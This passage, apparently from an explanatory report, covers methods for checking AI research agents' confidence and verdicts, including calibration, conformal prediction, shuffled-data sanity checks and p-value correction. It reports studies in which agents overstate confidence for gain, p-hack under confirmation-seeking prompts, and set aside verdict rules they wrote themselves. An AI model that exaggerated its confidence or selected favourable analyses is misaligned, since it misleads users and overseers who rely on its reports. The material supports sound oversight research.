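The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the agent, after the analysis, for the probability that its verdict is right. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. The answer can reveal doubts the agent did not report, such as doubt about a conflict between two sources, but not mistakes it has not noticed.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested two models' stated confidence on customer-service tasks. Successful runs had the higher stated confidence in 52% to 69% of comparisons with failed runs. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word as it writes did about as well (47% to 65%). Those probabilities partly measure how predictable the wording is, and developers of the leading models often don't make them available.

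Asking for the agent's confidence after every step does not solve the problem either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. The paper also shows that correct confidence in each step may not give correct confidence in the whole run. Suppose a run needs two steps to succeed, and the agent knows that each succeeds 50% of the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If one succeeds only when the other fails, the run never succeeds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%, which is wrong in both cases.

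### Agreement between repeated runs

An agent can also repeat the analysis from scratch, say ten times, and count how often it reaches the same verdict. If it finds a worthwhile gain from the shop's new checkout page in six runs but not in the other four, the verdict depends on choices it makes more or less at random, and the agent should tell the user. Its stated confidence may not reflect this.

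Agreement between runs is strong evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each run has a 60% chance of picking the right one of two equally plausible answers. Ten independent runs that all agree would be right about 98% of the time. But if all ten treat clicks on the "pay" button as payments, the last nine add no evidence, and the probability of being right stays at 60%.

Using different models is of limited help. Before the programming tasks began, Kaddour's three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After being told to look for problems, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those predictions were right. Repeating a run is also slow when each one takes days.

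### A second model as critic

A critic reads the report, the code and the logs, and lists the faults it finds before estimating the probability that the verdict is right. It can catch a specific mistake that every run shares, provided the mistake is visible in the files. In one of Kaddour's programming tasks, a neutral reviewer approved a one-line change with 85% confidence, but the change failed. A reviewer that had to look for bugs traced the new field through the code, found that another function would drop it, and put its confidence at 25%.

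The benefit varied between models. For Gemini and Claude, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more on failed work than on good work, though with so few tasks this could be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates equally on both, making the model more pessimistic without helping it detect failures.

A critic from a different developer may have different blind spots, but it is not automatically stricter. In a small comparison, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's work higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. The critic also needs the logs, since Luo and colleagues' reviewer did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Even with the logs, a critic can't find a fault that left no trace in the files, such as a log that silently skipped some customers.

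Someone also has to act on the criticism. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied mostly responded to accurate objections by adding caveats. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory where agents assess one another's work and can stop or redirect an investigation, which makes objections harder to ignore.

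### Calibration on finished cases

If an agent is consistently overconfident, its users can correct for that. They collect finished analyses that have known answers and were not used in training, then fit a curve that converts the agent's reported confidence into how often it was right. If the agent is right 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the curve corrects the 90% to 60%.

Kaddour and colleagues found that such a correction reduced the average gap between estimate and outcome for GPT-5.2-Codex from 42 percentage points to 1, while instructions to look for bugs reduced it only to 30. But the correction can't improve the order of the estimates, and the model barely distinguished its successes from its failures, so most corrected estimates must lie fairly close to its overall success rate of 35%. They are accurate on average, but an agent that must be 80% sure before answering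 would almost never answer.

A calibrated confidence score also describes a group of cases. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes this point about scientific models, whose scores show only that similar cases were often correct. An unusual bug in the current analysis does not change the score unless it changes something the score depends on.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses finished cases to decide which answers to rule out, and it comes with a guarantee that holds even if the agent's probabilities are badly wrong. For a guarantee of 95%, it works like this:

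1. Take 99 finished questions with known answers.
2. For each one, look up the probability that the agent had given to the answer that turned out to be right.
3. Find the fifth lowest of these probabilities. Suppose it is 15%.
4. For a new question, keep every answer to which the agent gives at least 15%.

The answers that stay above the cut-off will include the right one at least 95% of the time. If the agent puts the probability of a worthwhile gain from the new page at 70%, the alternative has 30%, both answers remain, and the agent reports the question as open. If it puts the probability at 90%, the alternative drops out and the agent can report the gain. An overconfident agent will sometimes have given the right answer a probability of only 2%, and the cut-off may then be that low. The agent would then have to be more than 98% sure to give a firm verdict, so it would report more questions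 as open.

The guarantee covers all questions, including those the agent leaves open. An open question never counts as an error, because both answers remain and one of them must be right. If an agent leaves 80 of 100 questions open, all five permitted errors could fall among the 20 firm verdicts, making a quarter of them wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits the error rate among firm verdicts, so it suits a user who acts only on those better.

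The method also assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. Roughly, if someone shuffled all 100 cases, each should be equally likely to be the new one. A new version of the model can break this assumption, and so can a user who starts asking harder questions. Lin and colleagues add that it may fail when several agents influence one another. Research poses a further difficulty because the questions with known answers are probably the easier ones. If someone had calibrated Opus only on the Livermore tasks with correct physics, its ranges would have needed little correction and would then have failed on the tasks with missing physics.

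### An agent that gains from being used

All of these methods assume that the agent tries to report its confidence honestly. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that has a reason to misreport it. The agent knows its chance of success on each task and tells the user whether that chance is high or low. The user then either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself. The agent keeps its fee even if it fails, but failures can damage its reputation and lose it the next job.

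They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game, meaning that an agent whom the user expects to be honest would gain by exaggerating. If the user believes that every agent is honest, she blames a failure on bad luck. A strategic agent will therefore exaggerate, because it can earn a fee without harming its reputation.

Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success, so it could not misreport out of ignorance. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, it was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 when playing the game. The game also reduced the difference in average confidence between its right and wrong answers from 28.5 points to 14. Users can correct for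 consistent overconfidence by lowering every figure, but this doesn't restore the lost difference between right and wrong answers.

The game made the payment explicit, whereas few users tell a research agent that it earns a fee when they rely on it. But training could create a similar incentive if people give higher ratings to reports that sound confident. Developers might weaken that incentive by taking the confidence figure from a separate model that is not rewarded when the user accepts the report, although Arghal and colleagues did not test this.

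## Testing whether the verdict comes from the data

A supervisor can test an agent's verdict without relying on what the agent reports about its own certainty. Software can rerun the agent, with no memory of earlier runs, on data that someone has altered in a known way. Renaming a column, for example, should not change the verdict, but deleting the payment records should. If the verdict changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when it should change, something other than the data is determining it.

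### Repeating the analysis in other reasonable ways

Researchers first tried this with people, in many-analyst studies, where independent teams use the same data to answer the same question and each team chooses its own method. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. In a 2022 study, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Such studies are rare because they take months or years to organise.

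Agents make them cheap to run. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 analyses from agents running on four 2025 models. The agents tested three hypotheses: the one about referees, one about whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and one about whether people who watch more national TV news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. Each agent received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made every other choice itself. Only the model and the tone of the prompt varied. The most sceptical prompt told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false, and the one at the opposite extreme openly encouraged it to search for an analysis that supported the hypothesis.

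A separate model then read the full record of every run and threw out those with invented results, the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. About two thirds of the runs passed. Even among these, the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt led to a verdict of "supported" 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the sceptical prompt did, depending on the dataset.

The agents reached their verdicts through choices that few readers would question. On the referee data, sceptical agents often accounted for the same player appearing many times, which widens the confidence interval, while confirmation-seeking agents used less cautious methods. On the programming data, confirmation-seeking agents removed extreme values much more often. On the TV data, they tended to ignore the survey weights, which correct for how the survey drew its sample.

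The gap is hard to interpret because the agents could only choose between "supported" and "not supported", and the second label also covered inconclusive evidence. Many of the sceptical agents may have meant "inconclusive" rather than "no". With a third label, the disagreement might have looked much milder.

Newer models also seem harder to sway with an opinion alone. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated a similar experiment in which agents play researchers with views for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. But GPT-6-Luna still gave way to a request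 for a "compelling" finding, so a supervisor should probably worry less about the user's opinions than about what the user asks the agent to deliver.

### Fixing the verdict rule before the results

Two agents can agree on every number and still disagree about the verdict. A verdict rule prevents this by specifying, before anyone sees the results, which results lead to which verdict. The online shop's rule could compare the confidence interval for the new page with both zero and the smallest gain that matters.

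Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the 73 teams' question about immigration to two agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent did the whole study 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a confirmatory prompt, which told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Every run produced a plan, code, a table of estimates and a written conclusion.

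| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly favour the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Verdicts that support the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans that contain a verdict rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The confirmatory prompt barely changed Claude Code's estimates, about three quarters of which still did not support the hypothesis. But Claude Code claimed support in nine in ten of its reports, so someone who checked only the estimates would have missed most of the prompt's effect.

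Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing rules. Of the twelve confirmatory runs in which Claude Code wrote no rule, at least ten ended in support, compared with two of the nine runs without a rule under the neutral prompt. The agent loosened a rule outright in only three cases. In one of them, it decided after the fact to count how many estimates pointed in the expected direction, and declared support because 16 of 18 did.

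Missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Of the 20 confirmatory runs, 18 ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight with a rule also ended in support. Just two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. A written rule apparently offers little protection if the agent that wrote it can ignore it in the conclusion. Codex wrote no rules under the neutral prompt, yet its verdicts hardly changed under the confirmatory one.

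The confirmatory prompt was also blunt. Claude Code did roughly what the user had asked for, and ordinary hints would probably have less effect. When the researchers said only that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy, supporting verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. These increases could easily be chance.

A short program, or a second agent that sees only the rule and the table of estimates, could pick the verdict instead of the agent that ran the analysis. The experiment did not test this remedy. The rule must then name the estimate it applies to. Five of Codex's confirmatory runs, compared with one neutral run, used a rule that counted a significant result on either of two measures of immigration as support. If two independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost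 10%.

Human researchers protect themselves by preregistration, putting the hypothesis and analysis plan on public record before they collect the data. This order is harder to guarantee with an agent, because one that already has the file can read it in seconds and write the "plan" afterwards. The supervisor can withhold the file until the agent has saved its plan. A shop with steady traffic can do better by letting the agent explore the first month of data and then applying the finished analysis, unchanged, to the second.

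*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adapts preregistration to studies in which a language model produces the data, for instance by labelling thousands of texts. In these studies, a researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher settles the procedure on current models and registers it with criteria for acceptable future models. They then run it on the first acceptable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the prompt to that model.

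The protocol was tested on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by an AI, which is presumably none. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, about 73% of the set-ups that produced a false finding on one model failed to produce it on the next. The other question used 100 pairs of food diaries and counted an error of three percentage points as a false finding. Chance can easily shift a rate by that much in a sample this small, so some of those findings were probably due to luck rather than a manipulated prompt. About a quarter of the false findings persisted when the model changed, so the protocol makes prompt manipulation less reliable but does not rule it out.

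### When disagreement means "inconclusive"

Suppose a supervisor has twenty analyses of the checkout test, of which twelve support the new page and eight don't. The split could have several causes, and only one of them justifies calling the question open.

The supervisor should begin by comparing estimates instead of verdicts. The two agents that studied vitamin D and depression had compatible estimates, so applying one verdict rule to both would have removed much of the conflict between their conclusions. Similarly, among the 73 human teams that studied immigration, the share of test results that supported the hypothesis accounted for only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

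If the estimates themselves differ, some of the analyses may be wrong. For example, an analysis is wrong if it treats clicks on the "pay" button as payments, or if it drops every visitor who saw both pages, because this undoes the random assignment that made the two groups comparable. If all eight dissenting analyses contain mistakes like these, the supervisor should discard them and report the verdict of the other twelve, since the disagreement came from the agents' mistakes and is not evidence about the page.

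In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, faulty work explained part of the spread. More than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking prompts failed the audit, compared with 23% of those with the neutral prompt. The differences between prompts were smaller after the audit but did not disappear. The researchers acknowledge that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on standards someone has to choose.

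An audit can itself be biased if the auditor finds more faults in results it dislikes. It is probably safest for the auditor to judge the method without seeing the estimates or verdicts. This isn't always possible, since an auditor needs the outputs to detect invented results, but one auditor can check that the numbers are real while another judges the choices behind them without seeing the results.

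Sometimes both sides are right because they answered different questions. If twelve agents counted refunded orders as sales and eight didn't, the page may raise orders without raising the money the shop keeps. The report should then give both answers, or the agent should ask the owner which one matters.

An AI system should report the analysis as inconclusive when the remaining analyses are sound and address the same question, their estimates lead to different verdicts under the same rule, and neither the data nor how they were collected gives a reason to prefer one. This happens more often with observational data than with a randomised test. In the immigration study, for example, researchers must decide which countries to include and which other differences between countries to adjust for, and informed people disagree about both. The report should name the choice that the answer depends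 on, so the reader knows what further evidence would settle the matter.

A vote among the analyses cannot replace this work. If 60% of runs support the new page, that does not mean the page has a 60% chance of working, because the split depends on which models and prompts the supervisor used. Gunsilius and colleagues raise this objection to a method that judges a result by how unusual it is among the results of other agents. Adding a few agents with extreme instructions would make an extreme result look ordinary, even though the data and the analysis behind that result had not changed.

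### Running the agent on data without a signal

Repeated runs may agree because the agent expects a particular result. An agent that expects small classes to help pupils, for example, might find that they do in any dataset about schools. A supervisor can test for this by removing any relationship from the data and checking whether the agent still finds one.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, turn this into a procedure for questions with a yes-or-no answer:

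1. Make altered versions of the task that shouldn't affect a competent analyst. The researchers used five alterations: adding irrelevant columns, replacing the column names with generic labels, swapping the column names around, and opening the question with a strong belief that the answer is yes, or that it is no.
2. Run the agent 20 times on each version. Each time, it gives a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), which makes 100 scores in all.
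3. Shuffle every column of the data separately. Each column keeps its values, but they no longer belong to the same rows, so any relationship between the columns disappears.
4. Repeat the 100 runs on the shuffled data.

Two checks then use these scores. The Yes check guards against a single lucky run by testing whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. A computer draws 10,000 new sets of 100 scores at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and averages each set. The agent passes if fewer than 5% of these averages are 50 or lower.

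The Overlap check compares the scores on real data with those on shuffled data. It smooths each set of scores into a curve with an area of 1 and measures the area that lies under both curves:

overlap = ∫ min(*f*<sub>real</sub>(*x*), *f*<sub>shuffled</sub>(*x*)) d*x*

An overlap of 0 means the agent responds completely differently to data and noise, and an overlap of 1 means it responds the same way to both. The researchers set the limit for passing at 0.2, which is a matter of judgement.

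They applied both checks to GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 published datasets. Five passed both, so a "yes" looks well supported there, and five failed both. The remaining dataset, caschools, covers the number of pupils per teacher in schools. Its average score of 55.8 comfortably passed the Yes check, but it failed the other check with an overlap of 0.28. A mortgage lending dataset had a slightly lower average, 53.5, and an overlap of only 0.10. Someone who looked only at the averages would have trusted the schools result at least as much as the mortgage result, even though the agent gave similar scores to signal-free versions of the schools data far more often than to signal-free versions of the mortgage data.

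On each of the 11 datasets, including the six that failed a check, at least one run ended in "yes". The agent sometimes found a strong relationship even in shuffled data. The researchers read those analyses and found that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

A separate experiment in the study helps show where the instability arises. The researchers split the analysis into steps and had a model compare the results of each step across the altered versions. The choice of the main variables was the most stable step, and the conclusion was the least stable. This fits with how easily Claude Code's conclusions diverged from its estimates in the immigration experiment.

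The agent's own assessment was a poor substitute for the repeated runs. A supervising agent read each report and its code and predicted how many of 100 similar analyses would come out more positive. The correlation between its predictions and the actual figures was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Most of the predictions fell between 30 and 70, so it was hedging instead of distinguishing stable results from unstable ones.

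Human analysts are not obviously more consistent than the agent. When three data scientists scored the 29 human reports on soccer referees on the same scale, 76% scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses. The agent's scores formed two tight groups, around 70 and around 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. Two such groups are a warning sign because the agent may be choosing between two analyses more or less at random, which an average near the middle could hide.

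The two checks can only confirm a "yes". A dataset that fails both may contain no relationship, a relationship in the opposite direction, or one that the agent missed. An agent that reports no effect should give about the same answer on real and shuffled data, whether its report is right or its method is too weak to find anything. To test a finding of no effect, a supervisor needs to plant an effect and see whether the agent finds it. For the shop, that means adding a gain of 2 percentage points, the smallest the owner cares about, to copies of the data. If the agent still reports no effect, its verdict on the real data isn't evidence that such a gain is absent. Rewolinski and colleagues did something similar in simulations. As they strengthened the planted signal, the agent's answers changed in the right direction.

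The full procedure takes 200 runs for one question. Most datasets settled into their final category within five runs on the real data, but the schools, mortgage and referee datasets needed far more. In those three, the answer was hardest to establish and a check was most useful.

### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

Shuffling every column destroys all the evidence. The correct response is much clearer when a supervisor removes or reverses only the evidence that decides the question. If the supervisor deletes the shop's payment records, the agent should report that it can't answer. If the supervisor swaps the labels of the two groups, an agent that found a gain from the new page should now find a loss of the same size.

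Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, ran such a test with 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell. For each question, they made three altered versions of the data files. They only reordered the data in the first, removed the evidence for the right answer in the second, and changed the data to support a different option in the third. Before running any agent, they checked each alteration with a statistic they had chosen in advance.

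One question was which of four genes identifies the cells that line blood vessels in a hamstring tendon. The right answer is PECAM1, and all 16 runs, from six agents, chose it with the original data. The researchers then deleted PECAM1 from the files, and all 16 runs still chose it. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and selected it as "the only option left". When the researchers swapped PECAM1's data with that of another of the four genes, only five runs switched to the gene that the data now supported.

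Across all 18 questions, three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li therefore define a stricter measure, evidence-grounded accuracy. It counts a correct answer only if the agent also changes its answer or objects when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it supports a different answer. On this measure, the Claude models scored 41%. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the three but the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, perhaps because it could answer fewer of the questions without the data.

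After the evidence was removed, the agents said in 35% of runs that the data could not decide the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. They had little choice, because the test had no option for "I can't tell". The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with an extra option, "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer".

| | Original data | Evidence withdrawn | Evidence reversed |
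|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses "insufficient" | 0% | 57% | 6% |
| Score for the original answer, without the option | 95% | 77% | 30% |
| Score for the original answer, with the option | 97% | 31% | 21% |

The option to give an inconclusive verdict more than halved the unsupported answers when evidence was missing, and it did no harm when the evidence was present. This is encouraging if the worry is that agents would use the verdict to avoid answering, although the questions were short and the agents could have answered most of them from memory. The option helped far less when the evidence was reversed. Reversed data do support an answer, so an inconclusive verdict would be wrong there, and the errors come from the agent favoring its prior answer over the data.

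The researchers tested that explanation by replacing the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So they could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge had interfered. A supervisor can do the same by renaming the shop's two pages "A" and "B" and not telling the agent which is new.

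Prior knowledge can help an agent spot problems in the data. One agent found that a gene known to be active in one type of light-sensing cell seemed to be active in another type. It concluded that the column was mislabelled, which was close to the truth. A good scientist might conclude the same, so the measure is somewhat harsh on agents that kept the original answer after a reversal. But a good scientist would also report the conflict, and in most of the runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned one.

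The multiple-choice format also makes the problem look worse than it might be in open research. If three options are clearly wrong and the question guarantees that one is right, choosing the fourth is sound reasoning even with no evidence for it. A crash investigator or a shop owner has no such guarantee. An agent that carries this habit into open research will blame the last cause left on its list, even though the true cause may not be on it.

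Anyone who alters data for such a test has to remove all traces of the change. In a trial run, an agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. The altered data must also lack the evidence, and the agent must have some way to tell that it is missing. In two genetics problems, the researchers removed the signal by shuffling measurements between individuals. The agents never objected and reported an effect close to zero, which is a fair reading of data that look complete.

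### Correcting the p-value for the agent's search

An agent can pass every check so far and still report a p-value that is too small, because it tried several analyses and kept the best one. Gunsilius and colleagues generated data for an imaginary employment programme that had no effect, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. A valid test chosen in advance would do so 5% of the time. The prompt also invited the agents to explain that the finding was exploratory, so some of the reports may not have been overclaims, but their p-values were still meaningless as reported.

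The usual remedy is to adjust for the number of analyses tried, and some agents did this unprompted. It doesn't work well here, because the agent has already used the data to decide which analyses to include in that count.

The researchers' alternative is to find out how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. If there is no effect, a valid p-value is 0.05 or less in 5% of datasets. Suppose the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis on those datasets as it is across all datasets. Then 10% of the datasets on which it chooses that analysis have a p-value of 0.05 or less, so a reported p-value of 0.05 should count as 0.10.

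In general, if *p* is the reported p-value, the corrected one is

*p*<sub>corrected</sub> = λ*p*

where λ is the probability of choosing the analysis when its p-value is *p* or lower, divided by the overall probability of choosing it. If the agent would have chosen the same analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction.

To estimate λ, the supervisor draws many small random samples from the original data and runs the agent's finished code on each, which takes almost no time. This sorts the samples into favourable ones, where the p-value is as low as the reported one or lower, and all the others. The supervisor then starts the agent afresh on samples of both kinds, with the original prompt, and counts how often it chooses the same analysis again. If that share is *s*<sub>1</sub> in the favourable samples and *s*<sub>0</sub> in the others, then

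λ = *s*<sub>1</sub> / (*p s*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) *s*<sub>0</sub>)

The researchers tried this on survey data about immigration and welfare from 46 countries. They asked GPT-6-Luna, on behalf of a pro-immigration think tank, to lead with its most compelling finding. The agent tested six survey questions and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". People in countries with more immigrants were less likely to want the government to support the unemployed (p = 0.0123). The agent then made the same choice in 79 of 500 favourable samples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%), which makes λ about 2.4 and the corrected p-value about 0.03. The original p-value overstated the evidence, but the result remained significant.

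In the simulations without any effect, the typical correction was far larger, with a median λ of 19, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. With enough reruns, the share of false findings fell from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three real studies where the researchers had ensured that the treatment had no effect, the share fell from 97% to 5.9%.

The correction makes the test miss more real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test detected it only about half the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. Correcting afterwards is therefore a fallback for when someone has already let the agent search, since fixing the analysis in advance takes less work and detects more real effects.

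The correction also takes hundreds of reruns for a single p-value. It assumes that the agent describes its own analysis truthfully, chooses analyses in similar ways on small and large samples, and repeats its original choice often enough to give an estimate. A request to "find something interesting" can lead to a different analysis every time, and in 19 of 99 simulated datasets the agent never repeated its original choice, so the method gave no estimate. The correction also doesn't cover a user who reads the results and rewrites the prompt, because nobody can rerun the user's decisions from scratch.

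If a p-value is no longer significant after correction, the verdict should usually be "inconclusive", because the correction takes away evidence for an effect without adding any against it.

### Trying to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak propose changing what agents try to do. Under their falsification-first standard, an agent that reaches a conclusion from existing data must then try to refute it, and the result is incomplete until it includes the best such attempt. The agent would look for other explanations, such as a hidden difference between the groups or measurement errors, and run the analyses most likely to expose them. Journals would require a package that reviewers can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

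They argue that scientists have always known they should try to refute their own findings, but a serious attempt took weeks that they could spend on the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce the most relevant objections that easily too, so an author has little excuse for leaving them out.

POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues presented in 2025, gives some idea of how this could work. It derives consequences that should hold if a hypothesis is true and tests them one after another. It combines the results as e-values, so it can stop testing at any point. According to Fa and Culjak, it validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time. It can still reach a wrong conclusion, for example from a significant association in one type of blood cell that doesn't reflect real regulation of the gene being studied.

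The proposal's weakness is that an agent can search for a refutation as selectively as for support. In Fa and Culjak's own demonstration, the agent told to find no link between vitamin D and depression found none. A critic allowed to try fifty analyses will almost always find one in which an effect loses its significance. A refutation should therefore meet the same standards as a claim. The critic should state in advance which result would count against the conclusion and why, and the supervisor should discount an objection that rests on a poor analysis or on a sample too small to detect the effect. It also seems wise to give the critic's task to a separate agent, since the one that wrote the report might choose tests that its conclusions would easily pass.

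Fa and Culjak go further and argue that anything an agent concludes without an experiment should count as a hypothesis. That seems too strict as a general rule. Accident investigators can't repeat a crash to confirm its cause, but they sometimes establish it beyond reasonable doubt from records and wreckage. Still, an experiment can reveal things that the other checks can't, because those checks all use data the agent already has.

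In the earlier example, the shop shows the old page in November and the new one in December, when Christmas shopping raises sales. Every reasonable analysis would find a gain, and the gain would also satisfy a verdict rule written in October. It would disappear if the data were shuffled and become a loss if the labels were swapped. The p-value would need no correction because the agent ran only one test. The verdict would come from the data, but it could still be wrong. To check what else changed between the two months, a critic could look at a sister site that kept the old page throughout. If its sales rose just as much in December, the new page probably did nothing. If there is no such site, the shop has to show both pages in the same month, and until it does, the agent should report the question as open.

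## Choosing between a qualified conclusion and none

Many analyses pass all of these checks and still don't settle the question. Suppose the evidence implies a 70% probability that the new checkout page brings a worthwhile gain. The agent could truthfully write either "the new page probably brings a worthwhile gain" or "this test doesn't settle whether it does". Which is better depends on how reliable the 70% estimate is and what readers will do with the sentence.

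### One result, two readers

Imagine that two shops get the same report on a new checkout page. The first can restore its old page in an afternoon. It would gain $4,000 if the new page works and lose $4,000 if it doesn't, so it should switch if the probability that the page works is above 50%. The second shop's checkout is built into the systems of many partner firms. It would also gain $4,000 if the page works, but would lose $36,000 if it doesn't, so it should switch only if the probability is above 90%.

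| Report | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| "The page works" | Switches, expected gain $1,600 | Switches, expected loss $8,000 |
| "Inconclusive" | Keeps the old page, $0 | Keeps the old page, $0 |
| "70% likely to work" | Switches, expected gain $1,600 | Keeps the old page, $0 |

The firm verdict harms the second shop, and a bare "inconclusive" leaves the first without the information it needs. If the agent reports the probability instead, each shop can compare it with its own threshold, as in Chow's rule, and the agent doesn't have to know what either shop could lose.

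A reader can always ignore a calibrated probability and act as if the report were inconclusive, so in principle the number can't make a careful reader worse off. Anyone who argues for withholding it has to show that the number is wrong, that it won't reach the reader, or that the reader will misuse it.

### Faithful uncertainty

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for qualified answers from language models. They discuss short factual questions that a model answers from memory, and they start with the downside of abstaining to avoid errors.

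In one simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence scores are well calibrated but separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher score 71% of the time. To cut the error rate to 5% by abstaining alone, the model has to give up 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it then answers 36 correctly instead of 75.

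Better confidence scores reduce the share of correct answers lost to abstention, but slowly. Yona and colleagues found that most published methods score the right answer above the wrong one in 70% to 85% of pairs. At 85%, the model still loses about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at 95% or more. The programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested ranked 51% to 64% of pairs correctly, so they would probably lose even more of their correct answers by abstaining.

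The alternative is to keep the doubtful answers and mark them as doubtful. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are right. If it must either assert or abstain, it has to discard the right answers to avoid giving the wrong ones. If it can write "I think, but I'm not sure", it can give the user all the answers and warn that each may be wrong. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently, and treat a hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to check.

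One goal for a model is faithful uncertainty, which means that the doubt it expresses in words matches its internal doubt about that particular answer. Internal doubt here means how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. A model that hedges every answer equally doesn't meet this goal. If it attached 60% confidence to every answer and was right 60% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its users wouldn't know which answers to check.

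Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is achievable because a model only has to report its own state, without knowing whether that state matches the world. For a research agent, this is also the main weakness. An agent that treats clicks on the "pay" button as payments in every run would faithfully express high confidence in a wrong conclusion. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can fix them. But the first shop needs to know how likely the page is to work, which it can't learn from the agent's consistency.

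They also discuss the objection that people prefer decisive answers and may see hedging as incompetence. They reply that a warning can be local, such as a flag on one date or one line of code. Local warnings suit research reports better than the blanket hedging in the personality paper that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

### When the probability is wrong

The first shop benefits from the 70% figure only if verdicts given that figure are right more than half the time. If they are right 60% of the time, the agent is overconfident, but the shop still gains $800 on average by switching.

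Agents have sometimes been much further off. Gemini 3 Pro was 77% confident on its programming tasks but right only 22% of the time. If the shop relied on an agent that overconfident, it would lose an average of $2,240 each time, so it would be better off with a bare "inconclusive".

An agent with no record on similar questions should therefore be reluctant to give a single figure for the chance that its verdict is right, but it may still be able to give a range. If it can defend a range of 55% to 85%, the first shop can switch and the second can't, as with 70%. If it can only defend 20% to 90%, the range is no use to either shop, and the agent should report the question as open. Either way, the report should include the estimate and its confidence interval.

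### How readers understand hedges

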